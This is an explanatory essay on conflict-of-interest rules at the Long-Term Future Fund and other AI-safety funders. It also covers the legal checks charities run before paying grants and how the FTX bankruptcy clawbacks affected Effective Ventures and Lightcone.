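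The fund's response depended on the kind of tie. A manager who had worked with the applicant, or was an old friend, usually still voted, and the fund disclosed the tie in its write-up of the grant. If the two shared a house, the fund usually sought outside opinions as well. The managers expected anyone with a past or present romantic tie to withdraw, but no such case had arisen. One manager had started dating an applicant, but only after all the votes were final.

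Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, proposed something much more precise on 5 February 2020. He had written the draft with the other managers and staff at CEA, which was working on its own rules about jobs and money. Under CEA's rules, a manager could not propose a grant to an organisation that employed them or had done so in the past year, and could join the decision only to argue against the grant. Habryka's draft added personal ties:

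| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together), a joint project worth $10,000 or 50 hours, or assessing the applicant for another job or grant | Disclosure, but not recusal |
| Shared home, a substantial romance that ended over a year ago, a partner's other partner, or a close friend or partner who depends on the applicant for work or money | Publication with the grant, unless the manager recuses |
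| Current romance or one that ended within a year, or close family | Recusal |

The managers expected to give a significant fraction of their grants to people they already knew. Habryka therefore wanted them to recuse themselves rarely and publish their ties instead. The fund would keep recusals private, so a manager who didn't want to publish a tie could step aside. Habryka also listed less obvious sources of bias, such as an old quarrel, a rival project, a large favour or a week together at a silent retreat.

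This precision made the draft awkward to publish. Commenters on *Request for Feedback* thought that references to drugs and to partners' partners would put off cautious donors, and that people might not apply if the fund could publish their romantic history. Habryka replied that vague policies don't work. He said that more than half of the conflicts of interest he had seen lead to abuses of power, in effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships that the organisations' general policies had failed to address. He offered the details only in private, so readers could not check this claim, but it is still a good reason for managers to have a precise list among themselves, even if donors see a shorter one.

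Exact rules also produced odd results. Habryka had lived in houses with 18 or more people and barely known most of them, so he suggested that the rule on shared homes might apply only to households of up to about seven. The draft did little for rejected applicants. The fund didn't announce rejections, so it would publish nothing if a manager's grudge had caused one.

EA Funds seems never to have adopted the draft. In 2021 it still intended to publish a polished policy, but had too few staff to finish one soon. It posted a beta version of its internal rules instead, which took nearly the opposite approach. A manager had to tell the chair about any relationship that could seriously bias their judgement, or appear to, including a close friendship, but didn't have to say what kind of relationship it was. By default, they took no part in the discussion or the vote and gave up access to the evaluation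 document so that colleagues could write freely. Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from a word of caution to dismissal and the return of the grant money.

The fund no longer had to tell the public anything, so donors had to trust recusals they couldn't see. It is unclear how long these rules stayed in force. When the LTFF advertised for a new chair in 2023, Linch Zhang said the job included creating processes to stop managers and grantees from abusing the fund for personal gain.

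### What a recusal takes away

Will Bradshaw, who commented on the 2020 draft, thought it obvious that managers should recuse themselves from applications by close friends and active collaborators. Ben Pace disagreed, quoting Open Philanthropy's account of hits-based giving, in which the foundation accepts that it sometimes can't separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. This would be a major problem for a funder that wanted only well-proven projects, but a funder looking for a few very large successes may lose more by excluding the people who know most.

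Habryka's own argument was mainly about the LTFF's size. Usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a particular project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers as a group could spend no more than an hour on each grant, too little time for an expert to pass on what she knew. In his experience, when managers recused themselves, they stopped arguing for the grant and nobody else took over, so the grant became much less likely. Knowing a fund manager would then hurt an applicant's chances.

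Jonas Vollmer, who was running EA Funds by the following year, saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still answer questions and her colleagues could still vote for the grant. They would also have to investigate it more thoroughly, which Habryka wanted anyway.

Habryka feared that the other managers would take the conflicted manager's word for it. Their votes would then reflect how much they trusted her, and donors would find it harder to see who had made the decision. Another commenter shared this concern but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the other managers should research the application themselves because the policy achieves nothing if the conflicted person still makes the decision in practice. The commenter pointed out that a US Supreme Court justice who steps aside from a case takes no part in the debate either.

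The effect of a recusal depends largely on whether colleagues can check what the recused manager tells them about the applicant. If she reports that he finished his last project and published the code, a colleague can confirm it in ten minutes. If her evidence is that she has talked to him for hundreds of hours and he thinks clearly, her colleagues can only decide whether to believe her, and her recusal is mostly a formality.

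A rough calculation shows what is at stake. An evaluator's score can be wrong because she likes the applicant, which pushes it upwards every time, or because she misjudges the work, which can push it either way. Statisticians combine the two by adding their squares:

expected squared error = bias² + (spread of random error)²

A friend who knows the field might overrate the applicant by half a point on the LTFF's scale and have a random error of 0.8 points, for a mean squared error of 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. A neutral colleague who doesn't know the field might have no bias but a random error of 1.2 points, for a mean squared error of 1.2² = 1.44. With these invented numbers, the friend is the better judge unless her bias exceeds about 0.9 points.

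This supports Habryka only if bias is modest, and nobody has measured how large it is. The calculation also treats all errors alike, but random errors sometimes help and sometimes hurt applicants the evaluators don't know, while bias helps the same circle of people in every round. Donors have reason to object to a decision that looks corrupt, even if it was the best available guess.

### A former housemate asks for $40,000

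Suppose an LTFF manager shared a flat for two years, until last year, with a man who now wants $40,000 to study the inner workings of language models. She is the only manager who follows his subject, and she would score his application 3.5, above the funding bar of 2.5.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) rule for such cases falls between the LTFF's two versions. Its recommenders declare their ties at the start of a round and vote on whether each one counts as a conflict. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't join the discussion or fund the project. This exclusion hurts the applicant less than it would at the LTFF, because any other recommender can fund the project without the group's approval.

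Discussion site moderators face similar conflicts, though they don't hand out money. Under rules the EA Forum (2025) moderators adopted in July 2025, a moderator with a conflict of interest should flag it, and the larger the conflict, the stronger the case for having a colleague take over. The moderator may still give an opinion, but should be far more careful when the conflict involves a partner or employer.

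Applied to the former housemate, the rules differ a good deal:

| Rules | The manager's role |
|---|---|
| LTFF practice, 2019 | Declares the tie, and colleagues decide whether she votes |
| LTFF draft, 2020 | Votes, and must declare the tie only if the two are still close |
| EA Funds, 2021 | Tells the chair, and by default does not discuss or vote, but can supply information |
| SFF | Cannot fund him if the other recommenders decide the tie counts |
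| EA Forum moderators, 2025 | Flags the tie and probably lets a colleague lead, but may give an opinion |

The 2020 draft is surprisingly lenient about former housemates. It has a waiting period for former lovers but not for former housemates, so an evaluator who lives with an applicant could in principle avoid publishing the tie by waiting until the applicant had moved out.

The fund could ask a second manager to assess him. At the LTFF's rate of about $3,400 in grants per hour of work, a $40,000 grant corresponds to nearly twelve hours, so spending another three hours is reasonable. But if the second manager gives him a 2, the two scores average 2.75 and he gets the money. Habryka considered giving conflicted managers' votes less weight, although he worried that this was too detailed for a written policy. If the conflicted manager's score counted half as much as her colleague's, the average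 would be exactly 2.5, which does not exceed the bar. If it didn't count at all, he would fail with a 2. The fund therefore has to settle the weight before anyone scores, or the managers can choose whichever rule gives the result they want.

An outside expert would help more, because the second manager doesn't know the subject. Neither the manager with the conflict nor the applicant should choose the expert. The expert should also declare their own ties, since specialists in a small field usually know one another.

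Everyone involved also needs to know how much weight outside opinions carry. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, the panel's member organisations give SFC, which facilitates the fund's grants, non-binding opinions on proposed grants. SFC had earlier told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, and SFC's chief executive took responsibility for the mistake. Evaluators who believe that someone else has a veto may check grants less carefully.

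Under the 2021 rules, EA Funds would consider sending an application to another good funder if recusal left nobody able to assess it. This removes the recused manager's influence unless she also works for the other funder. The ARM Fund would be a poor choice because it shares several people with the LTFF. The LTFF should also explain why it is passing the application on, or the new funder may assume that the LTFF rejected it. The applicant also has to wait longer and could lose a job offer or a collaborator as a result.

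If no suitable funder was available, EA Funds preferred an assessment by someone with a conflict of interest to no assessment, as long as the chair and the executive director had discussed it and considered extra safeguards. One of its examples was an AI safety researcher who lived with the only person at the fund who understood the research.

The weakest option is to leave the decision with the conflicted manager and require a higher score, because this corrects for a bias of unknown size and direction and adds no new information. If friendship adds half a point, raising the bar from 2.5 to 3.0 cancels it. But the manager knows the bar when she scores and could adjust her score to clear it. A scrupulous manager may also have already marked her friend down. If the two had fallen out, a higher bar would make the unfairness worse.

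Hobbs, another commenter on the draft, proposed that a third party inside the organisation decide how to handle each conflict, usually in a single email exchange, and keep a private record. The Australian public service does something similar. Habryka had been wary of an external board because he thought layers of boards spread responsibility until nobody has much at stake. Giving the decision to one named person avoids most of that problem, and the 2021 rules gave the chair roughly this job.

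For a $40,000 grant, a colleague should take over the application and consult one outside expert. The manager should write down what she knows, separating facts from impressions, and should not vote. If the fund makes the grant, it can state publicly that one manager had a personal tie to the applicant and did not vote. Donors could then count how often this happens without learning private details about the people involved.

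### Fund chairs employed by the main donor

A tie to another funder can also bias an evaluator. Bergal, the LTFF's chair, joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, and Max Daniel, who chaired EA Funds' infrastructure fund, joined in November 2022. Both did their EA Funds work as volunteers. Claire Zabel, who supervised them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Parikh, the head of EA Funds. In the year before August 2023, Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets.

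EA Funds knew about Bergal's new job when it appointed her. Vollmer and his colleague Sam Deere wrote in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021) that they expected the benefits of the dual role to outweigh the drawbacks. Zabel was one of four people on the committee that chose the managers. The members recused themselves from some discussions, but they had found the candidates through their own and their advisers' networks, partly because they wanted people they could vouch for as trustworthy.

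The LTFF was most useful when it funded good projects that Open Philanthropy had missed or disliked. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a chair who works for Open Philanthropy may find it harder to back a project that her employer has already turned down, and an applicant who has criticised Open Philanthropy might wonder whether the LTFF would treat her fairly.

EA Funds announced a partial separation from Open Philanthropy on 2 August 2023. The two fund chairs who worked at Open Philanthropy would step down, and EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone who worked there chair a fund again. Other fund managers could still work at both organizations. Parikh would meet with a different board member, who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

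Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with matching. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. The LTFF expected about $120,000 a month from other donors, or $360,000 with the match. It thought it could spend about $1 million a month well. To cover the remaining $640,000, it needed another $213,000 a month in donations, which the match would triple.

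Under this arrangement Open Philanthropy still supplied two of every three matched dollars, so the LTFF remained financially dependent on it. But other donors' opinions now determined how much Open Philanthropy gave. The match also depended on the funds continuing to operate broadly as before, which left Open Philanthropy some influence over them.

The LTFF had used up its match by 21 December 2023, so other donors had given it about $1.75 million in qualifying donations. The infrastructure fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million. Donors evidently preferred the LTFF, which would not have been visible if Open Philanthropy had simply given each fund a fixed grant.

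### Sending the LTFF's money through a manager's platform

When the LTFF closed, its managers sent most of the money they still controlled through Lightcone Commons, which one of them, Habryka, had founded. Lightcone normally takes 3% for running the platform and 2% for the evaluators. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, it waived both fees on the LTFF's money to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. On an expected contribution of about $2 million, the waiver was worth about $100,000.

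A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the fees were the smaller part of the problem. The field is so small, the commenter argued, that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, whether those people came from the LTFF or Lightcone. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. The commenter was right that the fees matter less, since they affect only five cents of each dollar and favouritism could affect all of it.

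Even with the waiver, Lightcone still had an interest in the LTFF's participation. A large first round helps a new platform attract donors, and the other expected contributions, about $22 million, would bring in about $1.1 million in fees at the standard rates. The LTFF's money was probably not needed to secure Tallinn's conditional $10 million, since the other funders' tentative contributions would have met his condition.

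Parikh's defence is that donors had trusted these particular managers, and the platform let them keep influencing where the money went. This is a good reason for the managers to allocate the money themselves, but a weaker reason for using Lightcone Commons, because they could have used their own voting system, as they planned to for some existing applicants. Parikh also valued the platform's handling of logistics and its coordination with other funders.

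He does not mention whether Habryka took part in the decision to use it, which would have been more informative to donors than the fee waiver. Parikh did disclose in the same announcement that he would advise TAIF, which also received some of the LTFF's money.

### Whether conflicts have changed any decisions

The clearest evidence comes from SFF and concerns the effect of recusal, not favouritism. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from two applications in a round that distributed $9.6 million. He agreed this was necessary for the Median Foundation but was less sure about Lightcone, which he believes received noticeably less money as a result. His recusal probably did affect the size of Lightcone's grant, but nobody can tell whether it made the round's decisions better or worse.

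He also noticed that applicants benefited from knowing recommenders, unless they were so close that the recommender had to recuse. Under such rules, an applicant does best when several evaluators like them but none is close enough to have to recuse. A strict rule about close friends doesn't address this milder advantage, which probably affects far more applications.

There is little direct evidence of favouritism at the LTFF. One longtime donor said in 2023 that grants from the LTFF and the infrastructure fund had looked to him like money for insiders' friends, but added that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. The managers agreed unanimously about recusals in 2019, which may mean that they were honest about their ties or only that they were reluctant to challenge one another.

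A higher success rate among the managers' acquaintances would not prove bias. When EA Funds recruited managers in 2021, candidates recommended directly by its contacts did better on anonymised work tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members. These tests were for a job, not grant applications, but they suggest that people inside a network can know more about who is talented, even if they also favour their friends.

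Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* is on a fixed page that outsiders can consult, and it includes a section on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. Applicants to the LTFF had to find its rules in forum comments. But a published policy only describes what evaluators should do, and a fund could easily collect better evidence of how they handle conflicts in practice.

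The LTFF could ask each recused manager to record a private score that doesn't count, then compare it with an unconflicted colleague's score. If the differences vary by about one point, 25 such applications would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 points. The fund could probably have collected that many in a year or two. Part of any gap would reflect the recused manager's knowledge of the applicant rather than personal liking. To separate the two, the fund would have to check whose scores better matched the results of the projects it funded.

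## Legal checks before a grant is paid

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) voted on which grants to recommend. Staff at the charity that held the money, first Effective Ventures and from 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then decided whether the charity could lawfully pay each grant. Parikh and colleagues describe this step as an internal review covering due diligence and legal compliance.

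The arrangement suits volunteer evaluators. An AI researcher who gives a fund five hours a week has no reason to know the tax law on foreign stipends, and the charity's trustees are legally responsible anyway. In England and Wales, trustees must check donors, beneficiaries and local partners, according to the Charity Commission's *Charities due diligence checks and monitoring end use of funds*. Effective Ventures had particular reason to be careful because the Commission had opened an inquiry into it after one of its donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

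### From approval to payment

Suppose the managers have approved $50,000 for our researcher. The charity's staff first need to identify the charitable purpose of her work. The IRS (the US tax authority) lists science and education as charitable purposes, but not AI safety. English law has 13 descriptions of charitable purposes and also requires a public benefit, according to the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *Apply for a grant*. A study of deception in language models should qualify in both countries if she publishes it. If she planned to give the results to a single AI company, the staff would find it much harder to show a public benefit.

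The staff also confirm who she is and whether the money will go to her, a company or a charity. A US payer will usually want a tax form. For payments abroad, the funder may have to check names against sanctions lists. Coefficient Giving screens the key staff and board members of foreign grantees against these lists, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It also pays only into an account in the grantee's name, a precaution that Charity Fraud Awareness Week's *Grant Fraud* (2018) recommends to funders.

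She and the charity then sign a grant agreement that sets out what the money is for. The fund manager who argued for her can't sign on the charity's behalf. She should be careful about spending money before everyone has signed. At Coefficient Giving, a grant normally takes effect with the last signature, and earlier expenses don't count towards it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants* gives a timetable for a programme that pays the running costs of effective altruism groups. Approval is conditional on due diligence. The form then arrives within three days, the agreement within two weeks and the money one or two weeks later, depending on the country, so even a $400 grant can take about a month to pay after approval. A grantee who has completed the form in the past two years can skip it, but one who changes bank accounts has to repeat it.

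### Public charities and private foundations

In the US, the rules depend on what kind of charity pays the grant. A public charity usually raises money from many donors, while a private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Private foundations face stricter rules because fewer outsiders watch them.

A private foundation can give to a US public charity with little difficulty, but to give to most other organisations it must exercise expenditure responsibility, a legal duty to supervise the grant. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out what this involves. Before paying, the foundation looks into the organisation's history, managers and past conduct. An officer or trustee of the grantee signs a promise to return misused money, keep accounts, report every year and stay out of lobbying and elections. The foundation collects the reports and tells the IRS about the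 grant in its own annual return.

A foundation that omits any of these steps owes tax on the grant, even if the grantee spent the money as intended. One foundation left a grant off its annual return and added it in a late correction, but the IRS still ruled that the grant was taxable. Because compliance depends mostly on whether the foundation supervised the grant properly, a foundation can still satisfy the rules when a grantee diverts the money, as long as the foundation tries to recover the loss and suspends further payments.

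Public charities don't have this statutory duty, but they must still make sure their money serves charitable purposes. The main US rules for awkward grants are roughly these:

| Grant | Private foundation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|
| To an individual for study or research | Needs IRS approval of its procedures in advance | Needs a charitable purpose and records of whom it chose and why |
| To a company | Expenditure responsibility | Must keep control over what the money is used for |
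| To a foreign organisation without US charitable status | Expenditure responsibility, or proof that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity | Must keep control over what the money is used for |
| For lobbying | Owes tax on the grant | Can support a limited amount |
| For a candidate's campaign | Prohibited | Prohibited |

English law doesn't divide charities in this way. According to its *Help Center*, EA Funds had to follow both systems because its host was a registered charity in England and Wales with a tax-exempt US arm.

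### Individuals and companies

The rule on individuals matters most to small funders because many of their applicants work alone. Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility Primer* (2010) describes it as covering grants for "travel, study, or other similar purposes", which probably includes our researcher's stipend. The IRS approves a foundation's procedures rather than each grant, so a foundation that makes hundreds of grants to individuals can spread the cost of approval across them. A family that wants to support three researchers may decide that getting approval isn't worth the trouble.

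Some funders don't make grants to individuals. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation excludes both individuals and grants below £30,000, although English law requires neither exclusion. In the US, donor-advised funds commonly require their grants to go to public charities, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. If Anthropic's employees put their money into such funds, much of it could reach independent researchers only through an intermediary charity.

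A charitable grant to a company risks enriching its owners. In an early call for applications, the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that it might be unable to fund for-profit organisations, but offered to show their proposals to private donors. Before it moved to rolling applications, EA Funds likewise said it was open to passing start-ups' applications to other funders. It told applicants that it could work around most of its constraints "except for some legal ones".

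A company can still do charitable work, such as Conjecture's AI safety workshop in Japan. A charity can more easily justify paying for a workshop or a free software tool than covering a company's general costs, because it can say exactly what the public gets. A private foundation can also lend to a company or buy its shares if the main aim is charitable. US law calls this a program-related investment, and the IRS's *Grants by private foundations* lists separate requirements for it.

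### Foreign recipients

A foreign organisation can apply to the IRS for recognition as a public charity. If it hasn't done so, a private foundation can ask a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser to decide whether the organisation is equivalent to one. The foundation can generally rely on the adviser's written opinion for two tax periods. It can instead exercise expenditure responsibility for the grant.

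Coefficient Giving says checks on foreign nonprofits commonly take 45 to 90 days, unless it can buy an existing equivalency certificate. That's a long wait for a six-month project. A state university abroad may be simpler to fund than a new nonprofit, because the IRS treats an arm of a foreign government as a public charity for this purpose.

An equivalency opinion doesn't help with a grant to an individual, because it covers only organisations. The funder still has to establish a charitable purpose, check sanctions and find a bank that will make the transfer. CEA warns groups outside the UK, US and Europe, particularly those in India, to apply early. The Charity Commission's *Due diligence, monitoring and verifying the end use of charitable funds* says that monitoring should be in proportion to the risk. A small English charity can therefore monitor a $2,000 conference grant more lightly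 than a $200,000 project in a country where it has no contacts.

### Lobbying and elections

A US public charity can't support a candidate, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of what it does. Comparing ways for AI companies to report accidents is ordinary policy research, but asking senators to vote for a reporting bill is lobbying, and a charity that funds it uses up part of its limited allowance. Ashgro also counts a paper published in support of proposed legislation as an attempt to influence it, so the research could count as lobbying too if the report included a few sentences endorsing the bill.

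An English charity may campaign for a change in the law that would further its purposes, but it can't support a party or candidate. Funders that want to support work these charities can't do need money from outside them. In the US, this money often goes to social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby without the limit that applies to public charities.

### What a fiscal sponsor takes on

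The LTFF's grants to Robert Miles and Alignment Ecosystem Development in 2023 or early 2024 went through Ashgro, a US public charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. This meant the LTFF's host had to check grants to a public charity rather than grants to an individual and a new group. For most US charities, Coefficient Giving only confirms that the charity is still active in the IRS database.

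Ashgro generally uses what lawyers call Model A sponsorship. The project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles the accounts, tax and legal compliance, and can work with projects in most countries. Its fee is typically 5% to 10% of the project's income, or $2,500 to $5,000 from our researcher's $50,000. Under a looser arrangement called Model C, the project remains a separate body and the sponsor grants it money. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to compare sponsors' oversight as well as their fees, since some restrict the use of funds much more than others.

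Some sponsors don't take projects as small as hers. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* advertises sponsorship by Convergence Analysis, a research group that charges about 7% of spending and only takes projects that spend at least $100,000 a year.

A Model A sponsor takes on considerable risk for its fee, because the project's debts and legal obligations belong to the sponsor, as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains. If our researcher leaks the personal data of people in her experiment, they can bring a claim against Ashgro. A $2,500 fee leaves little to cover such claims after a year of bookkeeping and payroll, so a sensible sponsor will be selective about whom it accepts, and the applicant has to satisfy the sponsor as well as the funder.

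The researcher also gives up some control. The sponsor legally owns her grant and, under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), any intellectual property the project creates, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The limits on lobbying still apply to her, since Ashgro has to follow them itself.

The LTFF was in a similar position because its fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures. In the summer of 2025, Effective Ventures was closing its grant systems while the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) tested replacements, according to CEA's *Important announcement for groups* (2025). EA Funds stopped due diligence and payments from 1 June to 31 July, although its managers continued to evaluate applications (EA Funds, 2025). Applicants they had recommended for funding by 1 June had to complete due diligence by 10 June or wait until August for the money.

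After the pause, EA Funds prioritised US nonprofits and UK charities at the LTFF and its infrastructure fund. It warned other organisations and individuals, whom the LTFF was best known for funding, to expect delays. Its Animal Welfare Fund could still accept every kind of applicant. Since all three funds had the same host, the cause was probably a shortage of administrative capacity rather than a change in what the law allowed.

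### Why almost every approved grant passes

Almost all approved grants pass due diligence at the ARM Fund, and Coefficient Giving says over 99% of its own do. The LTFF's pass rate is less clear. Between May 2023 and March 2024 it recommended $6,290,550 in grants and paid $5,363,105, leaving 18 of its 159 approved grants unpaid. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some applicants may have withdrawn or still been waiting for payment, but even if all 18 had failed their legal checks, 89% of approved grants would have passed.

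Unlike a quality filter, legal checks can be useful even if they pass 99% of applications, because they are mainly meant to find a lawful way to make a grant that the evaluators already want to make. The charity can limit the money to one part of a project, send it through a sponsor or ask for more documents. Coefficient Giving says that when one of its funding partners turns down a grant, it can almost always pay in another way. The few grants that can't go ahead may also be the ones that would have caused the charity the largest tax bills or the most trouble with its regulator.

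The pass rate also leaves out any grant that an evaluator never recommended because it looked too difficult to pay. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gives this as one of his reasons for leaving. He writes that most of the LTFF's grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of those he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA, including risk to its reputation. Over time, he began to limit himself to grants that CEA could easily handle.

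He gives no figures, so it's impossible to tell how many good projects this excluded. His account is still believable, because the work of checking a grant depends more on the recipient than on the amount. A $10,000 stipend for someone abroad can need more paperwork than $500,000 for a US charity. In 2023, someone at EA Funds estimated its operating costs at about $700,000 a year, much of which varied with the amount of money it moved.

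Parikh thinks CEA made a reasonable choice, and describes his objection as a personal preference rather than a problem that the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) inherits. But TAIF does seem to inherit the problem, because it belongs to the same charity, accepts the same kinds of applicant and has to obey the same laws. Its staff may mind the paperwork less than he did, but the work still has to be done.

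Parikh says that EA Funds and CEA are working on better processes for these grants, which remain within TAIF's scope. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that, when TAIF launched, EA Funds was close to hiring someone to run operations for all its funds. A full-time administrator could reuse standard agreements and learn which documents each country requires, which should speed up routine cases. This would help less with projects close to lobbying, where the difficulty is the charity's legal limit on lobbying.

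Lundin has promised figures on response times in a quarterly report. If he gave separate figures for individuals and registered charities, and counted the applications his team dropped because the applicants would be too hard to pay, donors could see whether the new process had solved Parikh's problem.

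## What the collapse of FTX changed

Funders' legal checks before payment are mainly on the recipient, but in 2022 the problem was a donor. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, created the Future Fund, which became a large new source of money for AI safety that year. In November 2022 FTX and its affiliates, including the trading firm Alameda Research, filed for bankruptcy after misusing customers' money. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for the fraud, according to Fortune (2024).

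Some of the Future Fund's grantees were still waiting for money it had promised. Others had been paid, but the bankruptcy estate, which collects a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors, might demand the money back. Suppose the Future Fund had promised our researcher $50,000, paid half in September 2022 and planned to pay the rest in December. She would never have received the second $25,000, and the estate could have asked her to return the first, which she was already spending on rent.

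Larger organisations made a similar mistake with promised money. Effective Ventures, which hosted the LTFF and about a dozen other projects, consisted of two separate charities, one British and one American. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity in January 2023, writes that during 2022 some of the projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid. He calls this a clear mistake, because the projects were using general funds that nobody had assigned to them.

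### More applications and fewer people to read them

Bergal writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the LTFF received more applications after the collapse. Each decision was also harder and had higher stakes, because the whole field had less money. The LTFF raised its funding bar in the month of the collapse, and rejected applicants had fewer other funders to try. At least one fund manager was also overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Bergal thinks the fund was significantly less reliable in the eight months that followed.

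The fund's monthly applications rose by about 30% between 2022 and early 2023, but they had been rising for years, and FTX's grantees may explain only part of the increase.

The former manager who replied to Bergal's post left the LTFF because of work on the Effective Ventures board after the collapse. This may be the person Bergal had in mind. The manager did not return because of doubts about the fund's reliance on personal networks and its light supervision. The fund had so few evaluators that its capacity fell noticeably when one of them had to deal with lawyers and regulators.

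### How a clawback works

The estate begins with a list of the bankrupt companies' payments and their dates. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can also use state laws, which often reach back about four years.

A bankrupt company's estate has to show that a payment was recoverable. It can argue that the company meant to defraud its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received too little in return. A donation easily fits the second argument, because the donor gets nothing of financial value back.

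Good faith alone may not protect a charity that received money from FTX. The usual defence protects a recipient who acted honestly and also gave the bankrupt company something of value. A landlord who rented FTX an office at a fair price could use it, but a charity that spent FTX's money on AI safety research gave the value to other people. Even if the charity has spent the money, the estate can seek the same amount from its other funds.

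US law has protected some gifts to charity since 1998. Habryka, whose organisation was then fighting an FTX claim, thought Congress should have extended this protection to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped, because the protection doesn't apply when the donor actually intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also opposed protecting very recent gifts, because that would let the owner of a failing company give away its creditors' money.

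The commenter also argued on moral grounds that a charity got at least some use out of FTX's money, while the customers FTX had cheated got nothing from the donation. This is a strong argument for returning unspent money, but it is harder to apply to a small organisation that has spent everything and would have to dismiss staff to repay. The customers' position later improved, though nobody could have counted on that in 2022. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*, from another of the estate's lawsuits, dates the confirmation of FTX's repayment plan to 8 October 2024, and Fortune reports that customers were to be repaid in full.

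Recipients of small grants were safer from lawsuits in practice. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes*, an EA Forum discussion, had read the court papers on Effective Ventures' American charity. According to the commenter, it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of money the charity had passed on, and these recipients might have extra defences. A researcher who had received $25,000 of FTX's money through another fund was therefore an unattractive target, but she had no guarantee that she wouldn't be sued and might have spent a year worrying about it.

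### What Lightcone paid

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, maintains the forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. It received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 through its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, and had spent or committed almost all of it by November.

FTX had also put down a $1 million deposit for a property purchase. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and the deposit was still with the title company when FTX collapsed. Habryka says Lightcone never owned this money, but the estate included it in its claim, bringing the total to about $5 million.

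Habryka left some of the estate's early messages unanswered. He spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed told him to wait, which he later thought was something of a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, or 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and the estate refused without a counteroffer. The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

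The two sides settled for $1.7 million. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal, Habryka describes this as around half of what Lightcone had received from FTX, and puts legal fees at another 15%. Measured against the $4 million in grants, the costs look like this:

| Item | Amount | Share of the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected offer | about $700,000 | 17.5% |
| Settlement | $1.7M | about 43% |
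| Legal fees | about $600,000 | 15% |
| Settlement and fees together | about $2.3M | about 58% |

Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Jaan Tallinn and SFC, the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supplied it, mostly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn would pay only half of what the fund's recommenders awarded Lightcone in future, until the amount withheld totalled $1.29 million. If they awarded $1 million a year, Lightcone would receive $500,000 a year for a little over two and a half years. In effect, it would be using new grants to pay for work it had done in 2022.

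Besides the settlement, Lightcone lost the Future Fund, which had been one of its three largest funders. Another of the three, Open Philanthropy, later stopped supporting it for unrelated reasons. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### Effective Ventures and the Charity Commission

Effective Ventures repaid a much larger share. Robinson announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million of this. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The commenter who read the court papers thought the charity had much better defences for the 2018 money, because it had arrived more than four years before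 the bankruptcy and Alameda may still have been solvent then.

About $750,000 of the American repayment related to money meant for the LTFF. That is about 8% of what the fund granted in the year to March 2023. The LTFF's ordinary donors didn't have to cover it. Robinson says all the settlement money came either from FTX or from donors who knew what their money was for and agreed to that use. He doesn't name those donors.

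Lightcone did not clearly do better than Effective Ventures by having spent its grants. Its lack of cash probably helped in the negotiations, since an estate can't collect money a charity doesn't have. But Lightcone also faced a lawsuit and large fees, and much of what Effective Ventures returned may have been money it had not yet used.

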